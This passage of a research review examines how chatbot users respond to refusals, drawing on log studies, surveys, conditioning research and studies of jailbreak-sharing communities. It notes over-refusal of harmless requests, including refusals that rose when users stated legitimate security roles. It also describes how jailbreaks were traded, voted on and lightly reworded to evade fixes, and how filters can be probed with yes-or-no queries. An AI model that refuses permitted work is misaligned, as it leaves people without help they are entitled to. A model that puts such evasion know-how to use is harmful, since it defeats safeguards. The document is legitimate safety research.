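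The main aim was to measure whether refusals drive people away. A plain comparison would mislead, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever reply they get. Kireyev gets around this by using the randomness in the models' replies. In one sample, ten conversations opened with exactly the same prompt, and the model refused nine times and answered once. When chance decides who gets the refusal, any difference in what users do next should come from the refusal itself. For prompts with no exact match, Kireyev compared conversations with similar content and similar risk scores. The quantity of interest is

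τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T = 1 means the model refused the first message in a conversation. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. The average τ is how much a refusal changes the chance that these users continue.

The adjustment made a large difference in some cases. With Koala-13B, an early open-weight chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but with the adjustment, the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points. Kireyev had enough data to estimate the effect in 13 samples, each covering one model on one set of logs. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect.

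Most people didn't continue after a refusal. Kireyev's counts add up to about 22,200 conversations in which the model refused the first message. The user sent another message in 3,046 of them, or about one in seven. Many of the other users would have left even if the model had answered. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, only around 36% to 41% of users continued after getting an answer.

However, some of the people who seem to have left will have opened a new chat and tried again. Kireyev's measure stops at the end of the conversation, and Deshmukh and colleagues found that people make most of their edits in a new one.

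Kireyev then had a language model sort the messages of those who stayed. The table leaves out empty messages.

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries a jailbreak or otherwise escalates | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Changes the topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4.3% | 1.9% |

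The figures in the first row aren't comparable, because after an answer that row includes ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a shorter version. The row also counts resending and rewording together. It is the closest measure of rewording in either log study, but it can't show how many people reworded their requests or whether rewording helped.

Escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. This is the best sign in the logs that some jailbreaks are reactions to refusals, and it counts against reading the 83.1% as proof that nearly all are planned. But Kireyev didn't adjust this comparison for how risky the prompts were. The models were more likely to refuse risky requests, and the people who sent them may have been more willing to escalate anyway. The Koala result shows how much of a raw gap can disappear after adjustment.

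Escalation is also rare as a share of all refusals. The 19.5% amounts to about 520 messages, or a little over 2% of the conversations that began with a refusal. Retries, rephrasings and empty messages together come to about 9%.

Refusals seemed to make people noticeably more likely to continue in only one sample, of GPT-3.5 users. The increase was 8 points, with a margin of error from −6 to +22. In that sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal contained no text. Sending an empty message, the simplest form of resending, made the model reply again, and when Kireyev checked some of these conversations, the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. The apparent increase shrank to about 2 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, which suggests that it came from a group of repeat users.

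People reword requests after many kinds of failure, so a second attempt needn't mean the user is challenging a safeguard. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022) examined conversations with chatbots that recommend products or films. Users mostly reworded when the chatbot had failed to understand them, and persistent users typically rephrased their request, then simplified it, then gave up. Someone who mistakes a refusal for a misunderstanding would probably do the same.

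There is little sign in such logs that users' attempts grow more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. The attempts stayed much the same as newer models produced less toxic output. If users were steadily learning from refusals how to attack safeguards, we might expect their attempts to become more elaborate. However, complexity is only a rough measure of skill, since a short, simple prompt can also work.

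### Old models and unusual users

The people in these logs aren't typical. WildChat's users found a free research site and agreed to have their chats published. Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that these users were unusually comfortable with technology and that some came because the site hid their identity. The median user has one tree, and the most active has 5,560. The researchers compared users with themselves and gave trees equal weight. These steps keep the heaviest users from dominating the resend figures, but they don't make the sample representative.

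The subject matter is also narrow. Someone who resends a request for an erotic story is hardly comparable to someone who wants help with a weapon, and the consequences of getting what they ask for are very different.

The models are also old. The newest WildChat conversations in Kireyev's samples are from July 2025 and used GPT-4.1 mini, and the LMSYS logs are from 2023. Current models may refuse less often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three newer open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from a version of WildChat without the toxic ones.

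Resending may also work less often now. When Jordan reran harmless prompts that current commercial models had refused, only about 2% to 14% got a mix of refusals and answers, depending on the model. These were test prompts rather than stories, so the results can't be compared directly with the 36% of resends in WildChat that weren't refused. But they suggest that when today's models refuse a harmless request, they will usually refuse it again.

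Filters may add to that stability, because a filter that gives the same text the same score will block it every time. Someone blocked this way would probably gain little by resending the same text and would have to change the request or go elsewhere.

### What users say they have done

Surveys reach people who would never use a research site. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 834 who answered the question about refusals, 351 (42%) said a chatbot had intentionally refused them an answer or a task. They asked only these 351 whether they had ever tried to get past a refusal, and 231 (28% of the 834) said they had.

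Grosse and Ebert don't report what share of the people who remembered a refusal had tried to get past one, but their counts imply 66% (231 of 351). This is a much better figure for the second link in the chain than the 28%, which includes people who had never met a refusal.

The survey's 66% and the logs could both be right, even though only about one logged conversation in seven continued after a refusal. The 66% is the share of people who said they had *ever* tried, while the logs count individual refusals. If someone has a 20% chance of retrying after each refusal, the chance that they retry at least once over five refusals is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 66% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a given refusal leads to a retry.

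The question is also ambiguous. It referred to output that the chatbot had refused "at first", which could suggest that the chatbot eventually produced it, so people who tried and failed may have answered no. Others may have said yes because they re-sent a message once or explained what they meant. The survey didn't cover what they did or whether it worked. The order of events is also unclear, because someone who set out to provoke a refusal for fun would say yes too. In early tests of the questionnaire, volunteers found the four questions on this topic unclear. The researchers revised the questions and tested them on four more people, who had only minor comments.

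Of the 231, 129 said they wanted to explore what the chatbot could do or where its limits were, 121 said they did it for entertainment, and 120, only a little over half, said they wanted particular information. Many gave more than one reason. For someone testing the limits, a refusal is part of the activity, so making refusals more consistent might do little to discourage them.

The survey gives only weak support for the idea that people learn from experience to push past refusals. Very long-term chatbot users were more likely than average to have tried, but so were people who had only just started. People who rated their own chatbot skills highly were also more likely to have tried, although no factor reliably predicted this once the researchers considered all the factors together. A single survey also can't show whether skill leads people to experiment or experimenting builds skill.

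### Explaining, accepting and going elsewhere

The logs and the survey provide little evidence about why people stop. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who use chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal, and interviewed six. They also spoke to therapists and other professionals. The numbers are far too small to show how common each reaction is, and people with a strong story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. But the interviews give possible reasons why some people in the logs left without comment.

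Several users wanted a chance to explain themselves. One had been chatting about how alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He would have liked it to check what he meant before pushing him away. Another user also wanted the chatbot to ask what she meant before refusing. In a chat log, such an explanation looks like any other retry, and it is hard to tell from a false story told to get past a safeguard. Explaining may not help either, since stating a legitimate role seemed to make refusals more likely in the cyber defence prompts that Campbell and colleagues studied.

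Others accepted the refusal, though not always happily. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and felt as if he were losing a friend. He later decided that it had been right and wished he had listened earlier, adding that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. Both would count as people who stopped, although the safeguard served its presumed purpose only for the first.

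After a series of refusals, one user left ChatGPT for Google's Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though in less depth than she wanted. Switching services takes no skill with wording and may be very effective, because models differ widely in what they refuse. Researchers can hardly see it, because a log from a single service shows only that the person left. Neither Kireyev's estimates of how many people continue nor Deshmukh and colleagues' count of resends includes it.

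People may also keep using a chatbot but tell it less. One psychologist told Tang and colleagues that when she has to act on a client's plans for suicide, the client often gets upset and says they won't tell her anything from then on, although she can hope to rebuild the trust over time. None of the six users reported hiding things from a chatbot after a refusal. If some people do, their later requests would look harmless in a log, and the chatbot would have less information for recognising a real danger.

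## What a successful retry teaches

After a successful retry, a user may conclude that persistence works, that the first wording was wrong, or that they had said too much about themselves. The WildChat studies counted retries but didn't test whether one success makes the same person more likely to retry next time. The case that users learn from retries therefore rests mostly on theory and on experiments with pigeons, gamblers and people pressing buttons.

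### Whether it pays to try again

In an invented example, a chatbot answers each borderline request 20% of the time, and every attempt is independent of the last. If p is the chance of an answer on one attempt, the chance of at least one answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which comes to 67% for five attempts.

Another invented chatbot always refuses half of these requests and answers each of the others 40% of the time. The average is still 20%, so someone who tested each request once couldn't tell the two chatbots apart. But the chance of getting an answer within five attempts is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

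| Attempts | Every request has a 20% chance | Half have no chance, half have a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | just under 50% |

With the mixed chatbot, each refusal makes it more likely that the request is one that never gets through. The next attempt has a 15% chance of working after one refusal and about a 3% chance after five. A sensible user would try once or twice more and then stop.

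Real models look more like the mixed chatbot, since most of the harmful prompts in Larsen's tests never got a full answer. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that prompts with obviously harmful words, such as "bomb", got slightly more consistent decisions than other prompts (r = 0.18). This weak correlation suggests that resending works least well on the most blatant requests.

This also limits what we can conclude from the WildChat logs, where Deshmukh and colleagues estimate that about 36% of resends avoided another refusal. If every resend had that chance independently, at least one of three would avoid a refusal 74% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the model would have kept refusing some of those requests however often people sent them.

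### What a reworded request reveals

Someone who rewords a request can learn about the rule behind the refusal. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule concerns the subject, in which case a reworded request gets through 5% of the time. They give the other 20% to the idea that a filter reacts to particular words, in which case rewording works 50% of the time. These numbers are invented too. If the reworded request gets an answer, the user's belief that the filter reacts to words should rise to

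(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

A second success raises the belief to 96%. If the first reworded request had failed, it would have fallen only from 20% to about 12%.

A successful retry changes a user's belief more than a failed one does. Success is ten times as likely if the filter reacts to words than if the rule concerns the subject, while failure is only about twice as likely if the rule concerns the subject. After one success, it would take four failures in a row to bring the belief that the filter reacts to words back below 20%. A safeguard that gives way only occasionally could therefore still persuade people that refusals depend on wording.

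However, the result depends heavily on the 5% figure. Suppose the user knows that chatbots sometimes change their answers by chance and expects a reworded request to get through 30% of the time even if the rule concerns the subject. One success then raises the belief only from 20% to 29%. The more random a chatbot's refusals are, the less a careful user should conclude from one success.

The belief may also be correct but narrow, as it would be for the person with the frozen computer. The log studies and Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't measure what people believed about the rules before and after a retry, so we don't know whether users update their beliefs in this way or apply what they learn to more dangerous subjects.

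### Credit for the wrong change

A user who overlooks chance can wrongly conclude that rewording a request got it answered. In a third invented example, 1,000 people each send a request that a chatbot answers 30% of the time, however they word it. It refuses 700 of them, and all 700 reword the request. Of these, 210 get an answer and credit the new wording, which made no difference. If all 210 word a similar request the same way, 63 succeed again. Under the assumptions of the previous example, those 63 people would be 96% sure that the filter reacts to words. They could check by sending the original wording several more times, but they have little reason to once they have their answer.

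The psychologist B. F. Skinner described something similar in birds in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He gave eight hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six developed clear habits, such as turning anticlockwise or swinging their heads like a pendulum. Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time. One bird, which had taken to hopping from side to side, hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. Skinner compared these habits to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck.

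Later experiments undermined his explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings, and found that nearly all of them came to peck at the wall around the feeder just before the food arrived. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, didn't see this pecking, but their birds behaved almost identically to one another, bobbing and stepping along the wall by the feeder from the first sessions. If accidental rewards had created the habits, different birds should have developed different ones. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding had probably set off the pigeons' natural food-seeking behaviour.

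The evidence from people is also weak. In an experiment described in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022), 20 students could pull any of three levers while rewards arrived on a timer, and only three developed a consistent superstitious habit. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that people may invent rules to explain a coincidence, so what looks like a habit formed by rewards may come from reasoning.

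That objection matters less for chatbot users than for Skinner's theory. Even if rewards don't form habits the way Skinner thought, a person can still credit the wrong change by reasoning badly from one coincidence.

An experiment with two buttons more closely resembles retrying. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental Control of Superstitious Responding in Humans*, sometimes rewarded presses on one button and never rewarded presses on the other, yet most people kept pressing both. Catania and Cutts thought this was because a rewarded press on the working button often came soon after a press on the useless one. When they imposed a delay between switching buttons and getting a reward, the useless presses stopped. Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt that accidental rewards were the cause, since changing the conditions could have affected behaviour in other ways. Still, a chatbot user who adds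 an explanation to a refused request and resends it is in a similar position. If the chatbot then complies, resending alone may have been enough, but the user will probably credit the explanation.

How often retries succeed should also affect whether users believe their rewording worked. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* describes a typical experiment in which people press one of two keys and then see a happy or a sad face, but the key has no effect on which face appears. People report some control over the happy face if it appears 75% of the time, but little or none if it appears 25% of the time. So users are most likely to form false beliefs about wording when a chatbot refuses a request only now and then, and will rarely think they have found a trick when their retries nearly always fail.

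Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe write in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* that people are also more likely to think they caused a result when it follows quickly, when they value it, and when instructions or prior knowledge lead them to expect a connection. All three conditions can apply to someone who edits a request on the advice of a help page and gets an answer within seconds. In the researchers' own experiment, pigeons pecked one of two keys to report whether an earlier peck had caused an event. The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going out and least accurate when it was food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues argue that an animal may be able to tell cause from coincidence and still act superstitiously if something biases it toward doing so.

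Practice can reduce the mistake. James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, asked people to decide whether to give patients a fictional drug, when 80% of the patients would recover with or without it. People overrated the drug, but their ratings became more accurate over 100 decisions. Few chatbot users will reword similar requests that often or get such clear feedback.

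### Rewards that come only sometimes

*Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) describes how the pattern of rewards affects behaviour. A reward can depend on how many times an animal responds or on how much time has passed, and the number or time can be fixed or variable. Resending a request to a chatbot that decides at random is most like playing a slot machine, where each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before.

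Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time tends to last longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation, described in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, is that it takes more failures to disprove an uncertain expectation. Suppose someone's retries work 90% of the time. They would see five failures in a row only once in 100,000 runs of five, so they would soon realise that something had changed. If retries work 30% of the time, five failures in a row happen in 17% of runs and are weak evidence of a change.

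The more common explanation is that animals learn from the failures. After many runs of failures that end in a reward, a failure prompts them to continue. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb compared the two explanations in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* and favoured this one. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a related theory in which animals get used to responding while frustrated. Similarly, a chatbot user might learn that an answer often follows a refusal.

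James and colleagues tested the effect on 122 people with a simulated slot machine. On each turn, players could gamble 3p or skip, and a win paid 20p on average. The machine paid out on 70% of plays for some players and 30% for others. Once a player had won more than £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and the researchers counted how often the player gambled over the next 50 turns. With a ten-second wait between turns, their statistical model implies about 26 gambles for people used to the 30% machine and 6 for people used to the 70% machine. With a three-second wait, the figures are about 19 and 8.

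Some of that difference may come from practice. A player would need roughly 250 gambles to win £10 on the 30% machine and about 75 on the 70% machine, so the people who kept going had also been playing for much longer. The researchers excluded three people from the 30% group who had stopped almost as soon as they reached £10. Unreliable rewards seem to have made people gamble for longer once the wins stopped, but while the machines were still paying, people gambled more often on the 70% machine.

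A smaller experiment had a similar result but also shows how hard it is to apply these findings to people. In *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) had five adults press buttons for points. On one visit every press of the right button earned points, and on another points came at unpredictable intervals. Most of the five persisted more after the unpredictable rewards, but people tended to keep pressing through 40 minutes without points on either visit. They also pressed more on buttons that had never earned anything.

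Mohamed and colleagues suggest that people may follow rules of their own, such as trying something else when the usual response stops working. People may also think the experimenter expects them to continue. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* notes that students' behaviour in experiments of this kind varies a lot and responds only weakly to the reward schedule.

This research compares people whose attempts sometimes worked with people whose attempts always worked. It predicts that if a developer made refusals firm, the first group would keep retrying for longer. It makes no prediction about people whose retries had never worked, because they have no successful habit to lose. We might still expect them to retry less than either group, but only because people tend to repeat what works. People sometimes cite this research to argue that unpredictable refusals must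 be especially habit-forming, but the effect is too narrow to show that.

Chatbot users also have more options than a pigeon in a cage or a player at a simulated slot machine. They can use another chatbot, read a notice about new rules, or hear from a friend that retrying no longer works. None of these experiments used a chatbot, so the prediction remains untested for chatbot users. The behavior in the logs that most resembles a learned habit is that of the repeat GPT-3.5 users who sent empty messages after refusals and often got what they wanted. Kireyev's data can't show whether they learned this from their own success or from someone else.

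### Finding the boundary from yes and no

Someone who sets out to learn how a filter works can do much better than casual trial and error. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek considered an attacker who can't see inside a filter but can send it messages and observe which ones it blocks. They studied filters that give weights to a message's features and block the message if the total is too high. They proved that an attacker can efficiently find a message that gets past this kind of filter while staying close to what they wanted to send, and showed that the method worked on real spam-filtering data.

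Yes-or-no answers can be enough to locate a boundary. Suppose the boundary is a number between 0 and 100, and each guess reveals only whether it is too high or too low. A player who halves the remaining range each time can narrow it to less than one unit in seven guesses, because 100 / 2⁷ is about 0.8. A real filter has many more features to explore, but each decision still reveals something about where the boundary lies.

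The proof doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because a safeguard built from a language model doesn't simply add up a fixed list of weights. The models often answered cyber defence prompts very similar to ones they refused, which suggests a much less tidy boundary. Campbell and colleagues leave open what that boundary represents.

Random inconsistency helps users who simply resend a refused request, but it slows attackers who are methodically mapping which requests a chatbot refuses. If the chatbot gives a misleading decision one time in five, an attacker can't trust a single answer. Asking five times and taking the majority would give the right result about 94% of the time, but would take five times as many queries. Inconsistency that depends on wording doesn't slow attackers this way, because the decision for each wording is stable.

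Developers can also change the filter while an attacker is studying it, and a long series of similar blocked requests may show up in account checks. Nothing in the WildChat studies suggests that ordinary users probe the filter this methodically. Most will at best learn a rule of thumb, such as avoiding a certain word, that may stop working with the next update.

### Learning to say less

People can also learn from a retry to be less open. In the cyber defence study, the models refused more often when students said they had permission. If a security worker mentions their job, gets a refusal, and then gets an answer after removing that detail, the obvious lesson is to leave the job out next time, which doesn't require lying.

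Few users could reliably learn from their own results that claiming permission makes a refusal more likely. When Campbell and colleagues had the claims of permission removed, the refusal rate fell by about 8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, a user would need to send roughly 350 requests with the claim and 350 without it. Users would more likely come to believe it from one or two striking cases, or from other people's advice.

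Users can learn the opposite lesson where stating a purpose helps. A shopkeeper who gets advice on shoplifting only after explaining why they need it learns to give a reason, and someone else could learn to invent one. If both lessons spread, stated roles would become less informative. In a hypothetical example, 100 people tell a chatbot that they work in security, and 90 of them do. If half of the real workers stop mentioning it and ten more impostors start, the share of true claims falls from 90% to 69% (45 of 65). A developer would then have more reason to distrust such claims, and honest users would gain even less by stating their role.

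Campbell and colleagues worry that the problem could be worse for AI agents that defend computer systems on their own. Developers will probably state an agent's role and authority in its standing instructions, which might increase refusals, and the agent may be unable to reword a refused request as a person would. A developer who noticed the extra refusals might remove the statement, leaving the model with less information about who authorised the work.

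The extra refusals have been observed, at least in models from 2024, but the loss of candour is still a prediction. Campbell and colleagues don't report whether students changed how they described themselves. One test would be whether students who claimed permission and were refused made fewer such claims later in the contest.

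## How workarounds spread between users

Few users could find a reliable workaround by retrying on their own, but many can copy one that someone else has posted. The best records of this copying come from 2023, when people openly traded jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models and the success rates researchers measured on them are now outdated, but the records are still useful for studying the people who found and shared workarounds.

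### The people who look for them

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. The group included researchers, students, an artist, Microsoft and Google employees, and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

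Most of them attacked chatbots in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. One described getting stuck for an hour or two on something he hadn't really meant to try. Many also mentioned recognition as a motive, and one had written a joke post that reached about 100,000 people. Others were worried about AI and wanted to prove that its safeguards would fail against a clever opponent.

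People looking for workarounds relied heavily on each other. One interviewee thought the Twitter scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people, who passed ideas back and forth like improv comedians. They were careful to give credit, and some collected other people's examples in blog posts. Even professionals whose job was to attack models turned to Twitter for ideas. Some people kept organised records, but most didn't, and much of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack.

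Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, which may be true of these 28 people but is weak evidence about jailbreak users in general. The researchers set out to study people who share their methods openly, and they include the absence of malice in their definition of the activity. Someone planning a fraud would have little reason to post about it or agree to an interview.

Experience seems to help users get around safeguards. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that users often succeeded whatever their expertise, but self-rated experts got more detailed answers and some novices failed every time. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, so part of their advantage was probably knowing other people's methods.

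### Posting and copying

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on how users had tagged them.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The one-time sharers therefore contributed more than twice as many prompts as these 28 (632 against about 250), and Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. But someone who opened a new account for every post would be counted as many amateurs.

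Far more people read these posts than wrote them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in late 2023, but the researchers found jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts there, a little over 1%. When Reddit banned the forum in December 2025, it had more than 229,000 users (PiunikaWeb, 2025), about 17 times as many, although many may never have tried anything they read. At the same time, the social network X was changing its own rules to make jailbreaking a punishable offence.

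Most workarounds did not spread far. Shen and colleagues describe 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts rather than groups of people. They scored each pair of prompts by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran an algorithm that picks out closely linked groups. About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the ones that don't. Luck could matter too, since a prompt that a popular account happens to post early will get more readers and more revisions.

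Prompts typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. But one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because Discord users had asked each other not to post it in public, where developers might see it. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three quarters of new jailbreaks. Some offered the prompt and a chatbot together, so users no longer had to copy anything.

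Many of these "jailbreaks" had a narrow purpose. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates from a larger set of prompts from the same project, leaving 2,674. Only 938 were general-purpose jailbreaks, which can be combined with any request. Another 1,036 were role-play prompts, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from a model. Much of the sharing in 2023 was therefore aimed at getting explicit content, like the stories in WildChat, so the total number of jailbreaks online is a poor guide to how many people wanted help with something dangerous.

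### Voting

Newcomers who find hundreds of prompts need a way to choose among them. JailbreakChat, a public website that collected general-purpose jailbreaks in 2023, let users vote each one up or down and ranked them by net votes. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December that year and tracked the votes for 76 prompts, among which the favourites changed several times.

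Votes don't reveal how often anyone used a prompt, so the researchers built a simple model of use. It has novices, who tend to pick whatever has the most votes, and experienced users, who tend to pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. If v_i is the number of net votes for prompt i and v_i′ is the rate at which it is growing, the chances of picking that prompt are

novice: v_i / Σ_j v_j

experienced user: v_i′ / Σ_j v_j′

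where any negative value counts as zero. Suppose an old prompt has 900 votes and gains 5 a day, while a new one has 100 and gains 20 a day. A novice picks the new prompt 10% of the time and an experienced user 80% of the time. Piet and colleagues assume an even mix of the two, which would give the new prompt 45% of all use with only a tenth of the votes. Nobody observed these two types of user, so the model only illustrates how a new method could catch on long before it reaches the top of the list.

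Voting is also an unreliable test of whether a workaround does anything, because voters can't tell whether they would have got an answer anyway. Imagine a useless trick for a chatbot that answers a share p of the relevant requests however people word them. If n people try the trick and each votes up after an answer and down after a refusal, the trick will end up on average with

n × (2p − 1)

net votes. With 100 voters and a chatbot that answers 30% of the time, the score is −40 and the trick sinks. If the chatbot answers 70% of the time, the score is +40 and the trick climbs the list. Voters can therefore weed out useless tricks when a chatbot mostly refuses, but they will promote them when it refuses only now and then. The problem gets worse if people who fail leave without voting.

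In 2023, some users may well have recommended jailbreaks that had lowered their chances of getting an answer. Shen and colleagues tested questions that OpenAI's policy didn't allow ChatGPT to answer. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one, so the shared prompts helped on average. But for questions about political lobbying, the models they tested were more likely to answer a plain request than one with a jailbreak attached. Anyone who used a jailbreak for such a request and got an answer could easily have recommended it to others.

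### After a fix

Posting a workaround also makes it easier for the developer to find. Inie and colleagues note that model developers used the same public collections as everyone else. Their interviewees knew a prompt that worked one day might fail the next, and most spent no more than an afternoon on any one attempt.

When Shen and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the shared jailbreak prompts had a success rate below 10%. The oldest and most widely copied family of prompts had already stopped spreading after October, perhaps because earlier fixes had made it useless. But the fixes were narrow enough that light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86%, so a user whose method had stopped working might have needed only a revised copy. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November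 2023, when OpenAI released updates. This suggests that people were adding to old prompts in response, although the dates alone can't prove it.

A partial fix can be enough to make a workaround fade. Suppose that each person who succeeds leads two more people to try. If the method works 60% of the time, 100 people trying it lead to 120 in the next round and about 620 after ten rounds. If a fix lowers the success rate to 40%, 100 people lead to 80 in the next round and only about 11 after ten. The workaround fades this way only if people hear about it from someone who has just succeeded. If it is on a public list, readers will keep finding it whether or not it still works.

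Revised copies also create work for developers. Piet and colleagues trained a filter on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. When they retrained it every week on its own decisions, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. They conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks changed gradually, as we would expect if people mostly revise each other's work. However, they made about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly from the 76 texts on JailbreakChat and adding different harmful questions, so real traffic may be more varied and harder to keep up with.

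### Complaints and tips on Sora

All of this concerns people who went to a special forum or website. A more recent study, *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025; led by a different Shen), looked at ordinary comment sections. It analysed 254 comments on 41 videos on Sora, OpenAI's video platform.

Some commenters complained that the rules kept changing, and one said the AI had refused something it allowed the day before. Others said Sora had blocked innocent videos without explanation or a way to appeal. In the same comment sections, people traded ways around the filter, including some for making videos of copyrighted cartoon characters. People also scolded each other for disrespecting the dead, using celebrities' faces without consent, and making real people say things they had never said. The researchers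 think that many users accept moderation in principle and mainly want it to be consistent and open.

This is close to what the claim about inconsistent refusals predicts, because people noticed the inconsistency and shared workarounds in the same place. The scolding also shows something mostly missing from the jailbreak studies, that at least some users had their own limits on what anyone should make, whatever the filter allowed. But the researchers don't report whether any one person did more than one of these things, so those who complained may not have shared any tips, and those who scolded others may never have tried to get past the filter.

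The study is good evidence that these reactions exist but very weak evidence of how common they are. The researchers chose only videos with at least ten comments, which means at least 410 comments in total. They left out the shortest comments, at least 156 (38%), and give no counts for each kind of comment. They stopped collecting when new comments added no new themes, which is a sensible way to find the range of opinions but doesn't produce a representative sample. All the comments were in English, and some users suspected that others in the discussion were bots.

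The researchers also didn't test the tips. One commenter said a trick worked every time, but if the filter did change from day to day, that person may have been lucky. The comments don't show whether anyone looked for a workaround because of an unfair block or wanted the cartoon characters from the start.

### Instagram's restricted tags

Unlike the chatbot studies, an older case offers a comparison with a similar service that had no restriction. In April 2012, Instagram began restricting hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and people who used them switched to altered spellings. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted tags, an average of about 40 each.

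Researchers measured how far each altered spelling was from the original by counting the letters someone would have to add, remove or replace. For example, "colour" and "color" are one letter apart. Over time, people used altered spellings more often, and the spellings became more different from the originals.

Twitter had no such restriction, so the researchers also sampled 4,043 tweets with the same tags or variants of them. On Instagram, the average share of posts with an altered spelling rose by 13.1 percentage points after the restrictions began. On Twitter it changed by 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts had an altered spelling, compared with 15.0% of the tweets. These shares are harder to compare, because the two sites had different users and Instagram's restrictions also limited which posts the researchers could search. But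 the change over time is strong evidence that the restrictions caused much of the increase.

New members used altered spellings the most and gradually went back to the standard ones. If people had learned mainly from having their own posts blocked, we would expect longer-standing members to use altered spellings more, since they would have had more blocks to learn from. The pattern fits better with newcomers picking up whatever the community was doing when they arrived. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may also have used extreme spellings to prove that they belonged or to claim a tag as their own. However, some apparent newcomers may have been old members who had lost their accounts and come back under new names, and they would have learned from experience.

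In the original study of this community, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) found that posts with altered spellings got more engagement. Stewart and colleagues found that posts with spellings further from the original got slightly more likes but no more comments. Likes may have encouraged people to invent new spellings, but the data can't show that anyone did it for that reason.

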